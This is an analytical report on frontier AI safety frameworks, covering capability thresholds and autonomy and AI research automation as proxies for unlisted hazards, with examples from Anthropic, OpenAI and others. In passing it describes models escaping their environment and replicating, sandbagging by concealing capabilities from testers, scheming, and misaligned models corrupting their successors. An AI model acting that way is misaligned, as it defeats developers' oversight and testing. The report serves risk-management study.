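# Autonomy and AI research automation as stand-ins for hazards that safety frameworks do not list

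## Capability categories, hazards and thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable general-purpose models for, and what it will do when a model reaches a stated limit. The first frameworks date to late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In late 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR a primer on the idea. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more did so later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's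 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The policies began as voluntary promises, and some governments have since written them into rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework and to describe the thresholds they use. Developers also revise their frameworks often. By the time it published its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

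Most developers already have procedures for ordinary problems, such as offensive output or leaks of personal data. A safety framework adds scrutiny for a short list of extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for listing a risk: the model adds something existing tools do not, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible.

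### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that commits the developer to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. To set one, the developer first writes a threat model, which describes who might use the model to cause harm, or how the model might cause it unaided, and by what steps. The developer then works out what the model would have to be able to do for this to happen. It tests each new model against the threshold and applies the safeguards if the model has reached it. Finally, it judges whether the safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough for release or further training. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a developer prepare for a danger that does not exist yet without applying the full safeguards years too early.

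OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

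On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and it added monitoring to all use of the model with tools. After further testing with automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also judged those safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard, but the company described only a partial delay, during which smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

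Comparing a test result with a threshold takes judgement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to satisfy Californian and European rules, OpenAI describes its routine tests as proxies. A low score can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has, so the company also consults experts and outside testers. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

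A developer can declare a threshold met even if no model has passed a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research. The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic based its statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction, but the filing's claim is a forecast.

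### Why developers measure capability

Developers want to limit risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its size. Aviation regulators can set limits on risk directly, for example as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, so they need substitutes, which the Frontier Model Forum compares in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). One is the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure and has tended to rise along with ability, but more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter. Another is capability, which is a better indicator of danger than computation and easier to measure than risk. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes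 a level of capability in these policies as a proxy for risk, with developers presuming that certain levels are unacceptable without protective measures.

A test score stands in for an ability, which in turn stands in for a risk. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological danger, which METR summarises, included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory biology questions. Good answers to the benchmark questions are evidence that a model could help someone with laboratory work, and that ability is evidence of a higher chance of an attack. Either inference can fail, and the second depends on factors outside the model.

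The most important of those is deployment context, meaning who uses a system, for what, at what scale, and with what tools, access and oversight. The same model poses different risks in a monitored chat window than it does with a bank account, a network connection and no oversight. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that thresholds set on capability alone may miss such factors. Meta instead uses what the Forum calls an outcome-based approach. It lists intolerable outcomes and scenarios leading to them, then assesses whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

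Risk also depends on what people could already do without the model. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices in biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Meta counts only outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not already make possible. A fixed comparison date gives a stable standard but can hold back a careful developer while careless ones proceed. Updating the comparison as tools improve allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk beyond the last, so none crosses a threshold on its own, but the total grows.

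### Hazard categories and generic capability categories

Frameworks sort their thresholds into categories, and the categories are of two quite different sorts.

A hazard category is a tracked area that a developer defines by a particular harm. In OpenAI's biological and chemical category, a model reaches the High level when it can meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Few steps separate this capability from an attack, so test designers know what to look for.

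A generic capability category is one that a developer defines by a broad ability that could contribute to many harms. In OpenAI's category for AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against those researchers in 2024. This threshold does not specify a weapon, victim or event. OpenAI describes the danger at the Critical level just as broadly, saying that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company's oversight can identify them.

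The main generic categories are AI research automation and autonomy. AI research automation means AI doing, or greatly speeding up, the research and engineering that produces better AI; developers also call this "AI R&D" or "self-improvement". Autonomy means a system's ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. Six of the twelve policies in METR's comparison (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list AI research automation as a threat model or as part of one. Microsoft files it under "advanced autonomy", where the High level includes completing a range of generalist tasks that would take a person several days. Other developers don't list AI research automation; the technology company G42, for example, lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

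The distinction between the two kinds of category is not perfectly sharp. Cyberattack is a hazard, but the skill behind it is general enough to affect every other category. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sealed environments and monitoring that constrain it, which would compromise the company's ability to track all the other risks. A useful check is whether the test designers worked backwards from one kind of event. If they did, the category is a hazard category, however versatile the skill.

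### The severity bar

Frameworks deliberately leave out many harms because they are too small. In 2025 OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It said that its wider safety work deals with many smaller risks, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

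Other thresholds are much lower. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or at least tens of billions of pounds of damage. California's law sets its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's later document sets a similar threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, so the company now uses two.

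Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital network without human supervision, and 200 patients die. The event would exceed California's threshold but fall well below OpenAI's 2025 threshold. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave no warning of the attack, its tests would not be at fault, because the company had decided to handle harms of that size by other means. A critic could still argue that the threshold is too high. But if 5,000 people died by a route that none of the tracked categories measured, the categories would have failed to detect exactly the kind of harm the framework exists for.

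OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, of which severity is one. There must be an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and tests must be able to track the capability closely. The harm must also reach OpenAI's severity threshold, be new in that existing tools could not cause it at that scale or cost, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that built up over ten years and remained reversible throughout would fail the last criterion, however large it became.

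### Hazards that are not on the list

An unlisted hazard is a possible source of severe harm that no category in a given framework names, so one developer's unlisted hazard may be another's tracked category. The term covers two situations that call for different remedies.

Persuasion is the clearest case of a hazard that a developer knew about and left out of its framework. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework and removed it in April 2025, on the stated ground that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and watch for violations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found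 OpenAI's reason unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to supply part of the answer, but pointed out that OpenAI's own earlier Critical threshold had described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation among its categories. OpenAI took it up again in the document it wrote for regulators, though it calls its approach there exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

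Nuclear and radiological weapons were another deliberate omission. In 2025 OpenAI placed them in a separate group of "research categories", for dangers that do not yet meet its five criteria. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant knowledge is secret and that a company cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

In the other situation, nobody has thought of the hazard. No one can give a current example, because anyone who could name the hazard would have thought of it. Pistillo gives a near example in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. OpenAI's later models displayed capabilities for scheming that the company's 2023 framework did not cover. The example is imperfect, since METR lists deceptive models among the concerns that some policies did evaluate.

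A developer can add a category for a hazard it knows it has omitted, but not for one nobody has imagined. OpenAI's criteria would exclude an unimagined hazard anyway, because the first criterion requires an identifiable causal path. That is a reasonable way to allocate limited testing resources, but it limits the list to hazards somebody has already thought of. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring how people use released models and consulting experts in fields outside the current list. Both can add hazards to the list, but the monitoring begins only after release.

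Some proposals would make the trigger more general still. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. These limits would not refer to any hazard. They would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

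If a safety framework's list of hazards is incomplete, a developer might hope that safeguards triggered by autonomy or AI research automation will also protect against the dangers it omits. Or it might hope only that crossing one of these thresholds will prompt it to look again for hazards. Both hopes assume that a hazard nobody has named would depend on the abilities that developers have chosen to measure.

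## The argument that broad capabilities cover hazards nobody has named

The case for generic capability categories starts with the idea that many different hazards would require the same abilities, which a developer can test for without knowing the hazards. The coverage claim is the hope that safeguards triggered when a model crosses a capability threshold will also protect against unlisted hazards, and the alarm claim is the hope that crossing the threshold will prompt a new search for such hazards.

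Developers cannot simply wait for accidents to reveal a missing hazard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why: the first serious accident could be irreversible or global, and models could gain abilities before anyone has built adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, made a similar point to policymakers while a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Many potential risks have not emerged yet, he argued, but they could emerge quickly, because AI no longer has the stable and well-understood limitations it once had. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

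Supporters of generic categories give three reasons for linking broad abilities to unnamed hazards. They argue that many unforeseen catastrophes would require a system that acts on its own. They also argue that automated AI research brings new abilities faster than people can identify their risks, and that strong general reasoning raises all dangerous abilities together.

### Autonomy as a prerequisite

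Large disasters are hard to cause on purpose. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early proposal for testing AI models for dangers on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. A catastrophe takes a long series of steps. If no human is directing the harm, the AI system itself must make a plan, obtain money or computers, work around obstacles and keep going when people try to stop it.

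These requirements stay much the same whether the result is a blackout, a financial collapse or an event that has no name yet. A developer that measures autonomy therefore measures a requirement that all of them share. Shevlane and colleagues include two such requirements in their list of nine dangerous capabilities. These are planning over long periods and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its environment, earns money and uses it to run other AI systems. Neither is tied to a particular weapon or victim. Google reasoned similarly in its 2024 framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), warning that a model able to acquire resources and sustain copies of itself could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks".

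The weakness of this argument is that a model could do badly on every test of autonomy and still be dangerous, because a person can supply the autonomy. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six "tripwires", or capability thresholds. One is an AI that can advise someone with a college education, some time and money, and no relevant expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The model only has to answer questions, while the person buys the materials, does the laboratory work and decides to continue. Two others concern how much an AI could improve a state's weapons or cyber programme, which people would still run.

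Shevlane and colleagues likewise write that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes provide a capability that a model lacks. METR's (2024) example protocol for evaluating autonomy targets systems that can accomplish substantive harmful tasks from start to finish on their own. That scope is sensible for a test, but it excludes harms in which people do an essential part of the work.

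A supporter can answer that developers have already named these counterexamples. Biological weapons are on nearly everyone's list, so they are poor evidence about hazards on no list. This reply has some merit. People thought of biological and nuclear weapons early because states had already built them, so existing lists lean toward harms that humans carry out. Hazards peculiar to AI may depend on autonomy more often. But the unnamed hazards could also include slow or diffuse harms in which no single system does much on its own. Any figure for the share of unnamed hazards that requires autonomy is a guess, because nobody can sample hazards that nobody has imagined.

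### Automated research as an accelerator

The acceleration route does not require an AI to act alone in the outside world, since a model could instead do the work of its developer's research staff. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the leading research teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers, and thought that a model able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel around the clock, as far as computing power allowed.

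New models would then arrive sooner, each with abilities that nobody had examined, and the people responsible for examining them would have no more time than before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes this as a gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and warns that institutions could become even less prepared than they are now.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI improves AI so quickly that highly capable or superhuman systems appear in a very short time. The paper describes two dangers that reinforce each other. Society would have less time to adapt, especially where threats developed faster than the measures against them. Human oversight could also weaken, and a model with aims its developers did not intend could then corrupt the development of its successors. Amazon has given a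 milder version of this concern as its reason for tracking automated AI R&D. Its safety evaluation of one of its models, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), warns of cycles in which each model boosts the next with minimal human oversight.

This argument avoids having to guess what the hazard will be, but it establishes less than it seems to. Automated research would make unnamed hazards arrive sooner, but they can also arise without it, because human researchers also produce models with surprising abilities. Shevlane and colleagues recount that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. A threshold for research automation would have given no warning of this improvement.

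Acceleration also benefits defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility of using AI forecasting to manage the assistance that models give to weapon makers, and says the outcome depends partly on whether forecasting or that assistance is easier to automate. Which side gains more is an open question, and the answer could differ by hazard.

It is also hard to say where the threshold lies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI. Yet researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete the line, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk that people fear.

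That remark applies to the other routes too. A category covers unnamed hazards because it is broad. To make it testable, a developer has to replace the broad ability with particular tasks, and each replacement may break the connection to the unnamed hazard.

### General ability as a common cause

Dangerous work requires many of the same skills as ordinary work, such as understanding technical writing, planning a project and finding out why an experiment failed. If improvement in these skills raises performance on nearly every task, a developer can infer from a high general score that the model has also improved at dangerous tasks nobody has tested. Shevlane and colleagues use a version of this argument when they say that the most capable models deserve the closest attention because a model that excels at a wider range of tasks has more opportunities to cause harm.

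Karnofsky expects AI research skills to appear before skills in other kinds of research, since developers deliberately train for them, experiments give quick results and the work needs little physical presence. Tests of AI research could therefore give early warning of research ability in other fields, and could also measure a model's general ability to solve problems, troubleshoot and coordinate. This is partly why he left out separate tripwires for subjects such as robotics and surveillance. He thinks even developers who do not expect a feedback loop should prioritise tests of AI research.

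Others would measure general ability more directly. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), suggested that OpenAI add one or two categories covering some mix of raw capability, intelligence and economic value. He worried that very able models put people under pressure to hand decisions over to them, and that they might cause harms nobody had foreseen. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's preparedness framework*, likewise called for safety levels based on general intelligence as well as narrow capabilities.

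Finding out how closely dangerous abilities follow general ability requires benchmark data. Even if they follow it closely, a general score rises gradually, so there is no obvious place to set a threshold. A low threshold would catch nearly every new model, and a high one could miss a danger that arose earlier. Shevlane and colleagues considered generically useful capabilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, relevant but left them off their list. Karnofsky mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible tripwires but does not include them in his main six.

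Some of the danger also lies outside the model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) attributes risks that are hard to anticipate to the combination of how capable AI systems are, how general they are and how deeply people have deployed them. A test of general reasoning measures at most the first two.

### What coverage requires

Whichever route a supporter takes, a generic category covers an unlisted hazard only if three conditions hold.

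- Dependence: the hazard requires the tracked ability.
- Timing: the threshold trips before the hazard becomes possible.
- Response: the safeguards that the threshold triggers also limit that hazard.

The routes mainly support the claim that unnamed hazards depend on broad capabilities. Separate support is needed to show that a developer's thresholds would be reached before such a hazard appears and that its safeguards would address it. Both depend on how the developer has written its thresholds and safeguards.

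A capability threshold can be triggered too late because testers underestimate a model, as happened with GPT-3, because the model conceals what it can do, or because the developer set the threshold too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists such concealment, known as "sandbagging", as one way advanced capabilities could undermine risk management.

Mowshowitz finds an example in OpenAI's 2025 framework. One of its two definitions of the Critical level for AI self-improvement is a generation of model progress (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Each generation would then take about four weeks. Mowshowitz calculates that by the time OpenAI could confirm the speed-up, it would be at least three generations further on, and probably four, because the new models would themselves accelerate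 the work. This definition is only a backstop, since the other, a superhuman AI research scientist, is meant to be met earlier. But the backstop would be close to useless for catching unlisted hazards in time.

He had raised a related objection in his 2023 essay. A developer that stops once its model reaches a critical level has already made the dangerous model, so he wanted developers to stop when further training might plausibly bring a model to that level.

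The response condition receives the least attention, and it may be the hardest to meet. Some safeguards address only one hazard, such as training a model to refuse questions about pathogens. Others are more general, such as protecting a model's weights, restricting access, monitoring all use, or slowing development. Only general safeguards have much chance of limiting a hazard that their designers never considered, so whether a threshold covers unnamed hazards depends on which kind of safeguard it triggers.

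OpenAI's safeguards for AI self-improvement would leave some unforeseen hazards uncovered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares the safeguards attached to each category. A High rating in biology triggers security controls and, for outside release, protection against misuse, while a High rating for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. These make the model harder to steal, but they would not stop a customer from using it in a harmful way that nobody had foreseen. They also would not restrain a model that misbehaved inside the company. Stein-Perlman wished that using such a model internally had triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

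Karnofsky suggests far more measures for the same threshold, including security strong enough to resist a well-resourced spy agency, a plan for preventing and detecting attempts by an AI to gain power, and a framework for regulatory oversight and international coordination. Because so many risks could develop at once, he also thinks it may be important to prepare for a wide variety of them, including some that look speculative today, before any model reaches the threshold.

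Another general safeguard is human understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* starts from the premise that oversight stops being meaningful once people's understanding of the work falls below some critical level. It proposes periodically testing what people understand without assistance, with the institution taking corrective action if they fall short. These tests could help against many hazards because they do not require knowing what the hazard is, but their success would depend on setting the critical level correctly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a similar uncertainty. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

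### An illustrative calculation

Because a hazard has to meet all three conditions, moderate success on each produces low coverage overall. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 70% of unlisted hazards require a tracked ability. Of those, suppose the threshold trips in time for 60%. Of the ones that remain, suppose the triggered safeguards limit half. The share that the generic category covers is

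0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.21, or 21%.

For every 100 unlisted hazards, the result looks like this:

| Outcome | Hazards |
|---|---|
| The hazard does not require a tracked ability | 30 |
| It requires one, but becomes possible before the threshold trips | 28 |
| The threshold trips in time, but the safeguards do not limit the hazard | 21 |
| The safeguards limit the hazard | 21 |

Coverage is sensitive to all three conditions. If each held 90% of the time, coverage would be about 73%. For coverage to reach half of the hazards, each would need to hold about 79% of the time. A developer that is confident only of dependence has therefore established very little about coverage.

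The second and third figures apply only to hazards that have met the earlier conditions. If 70%, 60% and 50% were instead separate shares of all unlisted hazards, multiplying them would be valid only if the conditions were independent. Coverage could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how much the three groups overlapped.

Counting hazards equally may understate the value of a generic category, because the worst harms are probably harder to bring about and so more likely to need a capable, autonomous system. If the 21 covered hazards were on average twice as damaging as the other 79, the category would cover about 35% of the total potential harm. It could also cover less than 21%, for instance if the most damaging hazards became possible just before a threshold was crossed.

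### Why the alarm claim is easier to defend

The alarm claim needs dependence and timing but not response, because the developer can look for the new hazard and design a protection for it instead of relying on protections designed for another purpose. In the illustration, the threshold is crossed in time for 42 of the 100 hazards, twice the number that the safeguards limit.

A tripped autonomy threshold does not show where the danger lies, so it adds coverage beyond what the triggered safeguards provide only if the developer actually searches for hazards. If the search found a third of the 42 hazards, the developer would learn of 14. Seven of these would be among the 21 that the triggered safeguards failed to limit, so the number of hazards the developer could limit would rise from 21 to 28, provided it could build the missing protections in time.

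Several writers have suggested how to search for hazards nobody has named. Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually, watching how it behaves and designing new tests based on the results. They also want developers to give outside researchers access to models and to share concerning results with one another. Pistillo passes on a suggestion that developers use established risk-management methods. These include Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts revises its judgements over several rounds, and fishbone diagrams, which trace an outcome back to its possible causes. Karnofsky proposes a formal exercise in which a broad group of experts helps list and classify all plausible threats.

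All of these can be done without waiting for a threshold, but a threshold probably helps most by making the search a priority. Searching takes time from specialists who have other work, and a developer that has committed in advance to search at a certain point will find it harder to put off. A threshold can also help to choose the moment, because a search done when models can barely carry out a task will miss hazards that need much stronger models. But a developer crosses each threshold only once, so finding hazards that become possible later requires either a higher threshold or continuous searching.

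### The dispute over unnamed hazards

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a continuous process for finding "unknown unknowns". It dropped the promise in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The new criteria require an identifiable causal path, so they exclude hazards nobody has named.

Mowshowitz thinks it is a basic mistake to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", an approach he calls doomed, especially for autonomy. He objected to OpenAI's decision to move long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and surviving without help) into its untracked "research categories". He argued that unknown unknowns should count as a threat category without anyone having to identify them first.

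He accepts that a list of threats can work against predictable dangers, including models that do only what humans could anticipate. But he argues that a system more capable than its testers could find a path they had not considered, and OpenAI's procedure covers only the plausible paths its staff can think of. Shevlane and colleagues share part of this concern. They list unknown threat models among the limits of testing, add that highly capable models could find creative strategies for reaching their goals, and conclude that testing is necessary but not sufficient.

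Stein-Perlman, by contrast, welcomed the removal of the unknown unknowns category, writing "good, that never made sense and OpenAI ignored it." OpenAI could have fixed the second problem by using the category, but the first is more fundamental. He did not explain why the category never made sense, but one argument for it is that a category needs a test, a threshold for failing it and a safeguard to apply. A developer cannot specify any of these for a hazard nobody has named, so it could offer only an opinion about the risk.

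Mowshowitz once rated GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, on a scale where 4 was critical, and gave it 2.2 for unknown unknowns, the highest of his five ratings. That number reflected his unease, and another careful observer could have chosen a very different one. He would probably reply that an uncertain judgement is better than none. Where OpenAI said that more research was needed to measure a risk, he asked it to make a qualitative assessment in the meantime, and to treat a model as High if it suspected that the model might be.

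Both critics want developers to take autonomy seriously, but they disagree about whether a framework should also have a category for unknown unknowns, which has no defined content. Stein-Perlman thought the new research categories seemed good. He wrote that long-range autonomy may be the crucial capability for triggering safeguards against misaligned models, and he complained that it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure it.

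Karnofsky's tripwires suggest a compromise between them. He requires every tripwire to be connected to a plausible threat model with very high potential damage, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. That standard is similar in spirit to OpenAI's. Yet he includes AI research automation partly because it could lead to "a wide set of quickly emerging, difficult-to-predict risks". He describes a specific path up to the acceleration of research but leaves open what happens after that, so a developer can test for the part it can describe without claiming to know the outcome.

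He also wants each tripwire to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that a developer could in principle run for a capability. For weapons advice, the model might guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For research automation, it could do the everyday work of an AI company's engineers. This answers much of the complaint about vague categories. However, a limit eval for research automation can only show that the model does research well. No test of the model can check the further assumption that a particular unnamed hazard depends on that ability.

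## What developers' own frameworks say these categories are for

Developers have explained their generic categories more cautiously than outside supporters of the idea have. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have not promised that safeguards triggered by autonomy or AI research automation will also protect against hazards nobody has named. Several of them do promise to look again for hazards as models become more capable, which is the alarm claim. Some have also tied a generic threshold to safeguards broad enough to give partial protection against unlisted hazards, whether or not they intended this. A developer's stated reason for a category can therefore differ from the category's effect, and both have changed since 2023.

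### Autonomy in the frameworks of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic set the threshold for self-copying at a 50% success rate across a set of test tasks.

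Anthropic monitored autonomy because a system able to spread by itself might act against the wishes of its designers and users, and so become dangerous even if nobody set out to misuse it. Anthropic offered autonomy as a response to that specific worry, not as a substitute for hazards it had failed to list. The policy covered only large-scale devastation that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic called indirect harm, in which AI plays a part in some wider social process, important but outside the document's scope. The policy's thresholds therefore could not cover slow harms with many contributing causes.

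The safeguards were broader than the reason for them. Anthropic required the same ones when a model crossed either threshold: security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model, controls on use inside the company, automated detection of misuse, and intensive expert testing before release. A model that reached the autonomy threshold but gave no useful help with weapons would still have needed all of these. In practice this comes close to covering unlisted hazards, since automated detection might catch a harmful use that nobody had predicted. But Anthropic aimed the measures at catastrophic misuse, and people who build a detector or probe a model for weaknesses have to decide what to look for.

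Anthropic also set the autonomy threshold early. The tests assumed that no human would step in to stop the model, and Anthropic thought this greatly limited the risk from a model that passed them. The company committed to defining the level 4 tests before it trained any level 3 model, so that approaching one level would force it to think about the dangers of the next. It called this "building the airplane while flying it".

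OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and gave a more general reason for its categories. OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It described these as an attempt to find the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it "could reasonably envision". On this view, a developer does not need a category for every possible disaster, because each disaster would require at least one of the four abilities.

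Much of that argument was about autonomy. OpenAI called it a prerequisite for a model to steal itself from the company's servers, improve itself and acquire resources. It said autonomy would also enable large-scale misuse that could adapt to its surroundings and evade attempts to shut it down. At the Critical level, a model could survive and replicate with minimal instruction, escape despite OpenAI's existing security, or conduct AI research with no human involvement. OpenAI expected that a model able to survive and replicate would make goal-directed plans across many kinds of work, from running computer commands to organising jobs on a freelancing website. It also said fully automated research could set off a burst of progress too fast for people to anticipate or react to.

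The phrase "could reasonably envision" restricts the claim to hazards OpenAI had already imagined. The company wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and left the rest to the separate process for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team would watch for new kinds of misuse, follow outside research, argue for new categories when warranted, and report monthly to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board. This process ran continuously and did not depend on a model reaching a capability threshold. If OpenAI had believed that autonomy already covered the unknown hazards, it would have had much less need to search for them. The 2023 framework therefore makes something like the coverage claim for hazards OpenAI could envision, and neither claim for other hazards.

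OpenAI's (2023) framework set the same safeguards for every risk category. If a model scored High in any category before safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten security and could not release the model until safeguards had lowered the score to Medium. If it scored Critical, OpenAI had to stop work on capabilities, though not on safety, until safeguards had lowered the score to High. A High autonomy score would therefore have delayed release, and the delay would have prevented harm from customers' use of the model, including harm nobody had foreseen. But OpenAI could have ended the delay by reducing the autonomy risk alone, for instance by releasing the model only to trusted parties. The framework also defined deployment as release for outside use, so OpenAI's own staff could have kept working with the model.

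### Autonomy becomes a checkpoint

In 2024, Google DeepMind warned about hard-to-predict risks from self-copying models. Of the early texts, this warning is the closest to an open statement that autonomy stands in for dangers a developer cannot specify. Unpredictable risks are a good reason to watch a capability, but developers cannot be sure that their safeguards against such risks are the right ones.

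Anthropic moved further towards the alarm claim in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its policy replaced the self-copying threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt Anthropic to review whether its list of hazards was still adequate, but would not by itself require stronger safeguards. The company also asked its staff to make a case that every substantial threat model had an evaluation.

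That is almost exactly the alarm claim. Even if staff can show that they searched carefully, they cannot show that they missed nothing. The requirement is still useful because somebody has to write the case down, and others can then criticize it. A drawback of the change is that a highly autonomous model would first have come under a review, whereas under the 2023 policy it would have come under controls on misuse and access.

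Anthropic later broadened its practice of re-evaluation. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its framework added a commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). A model that reached a threshold for biological weapons could therefore lead Anthropic to re-evaluate the whole list.

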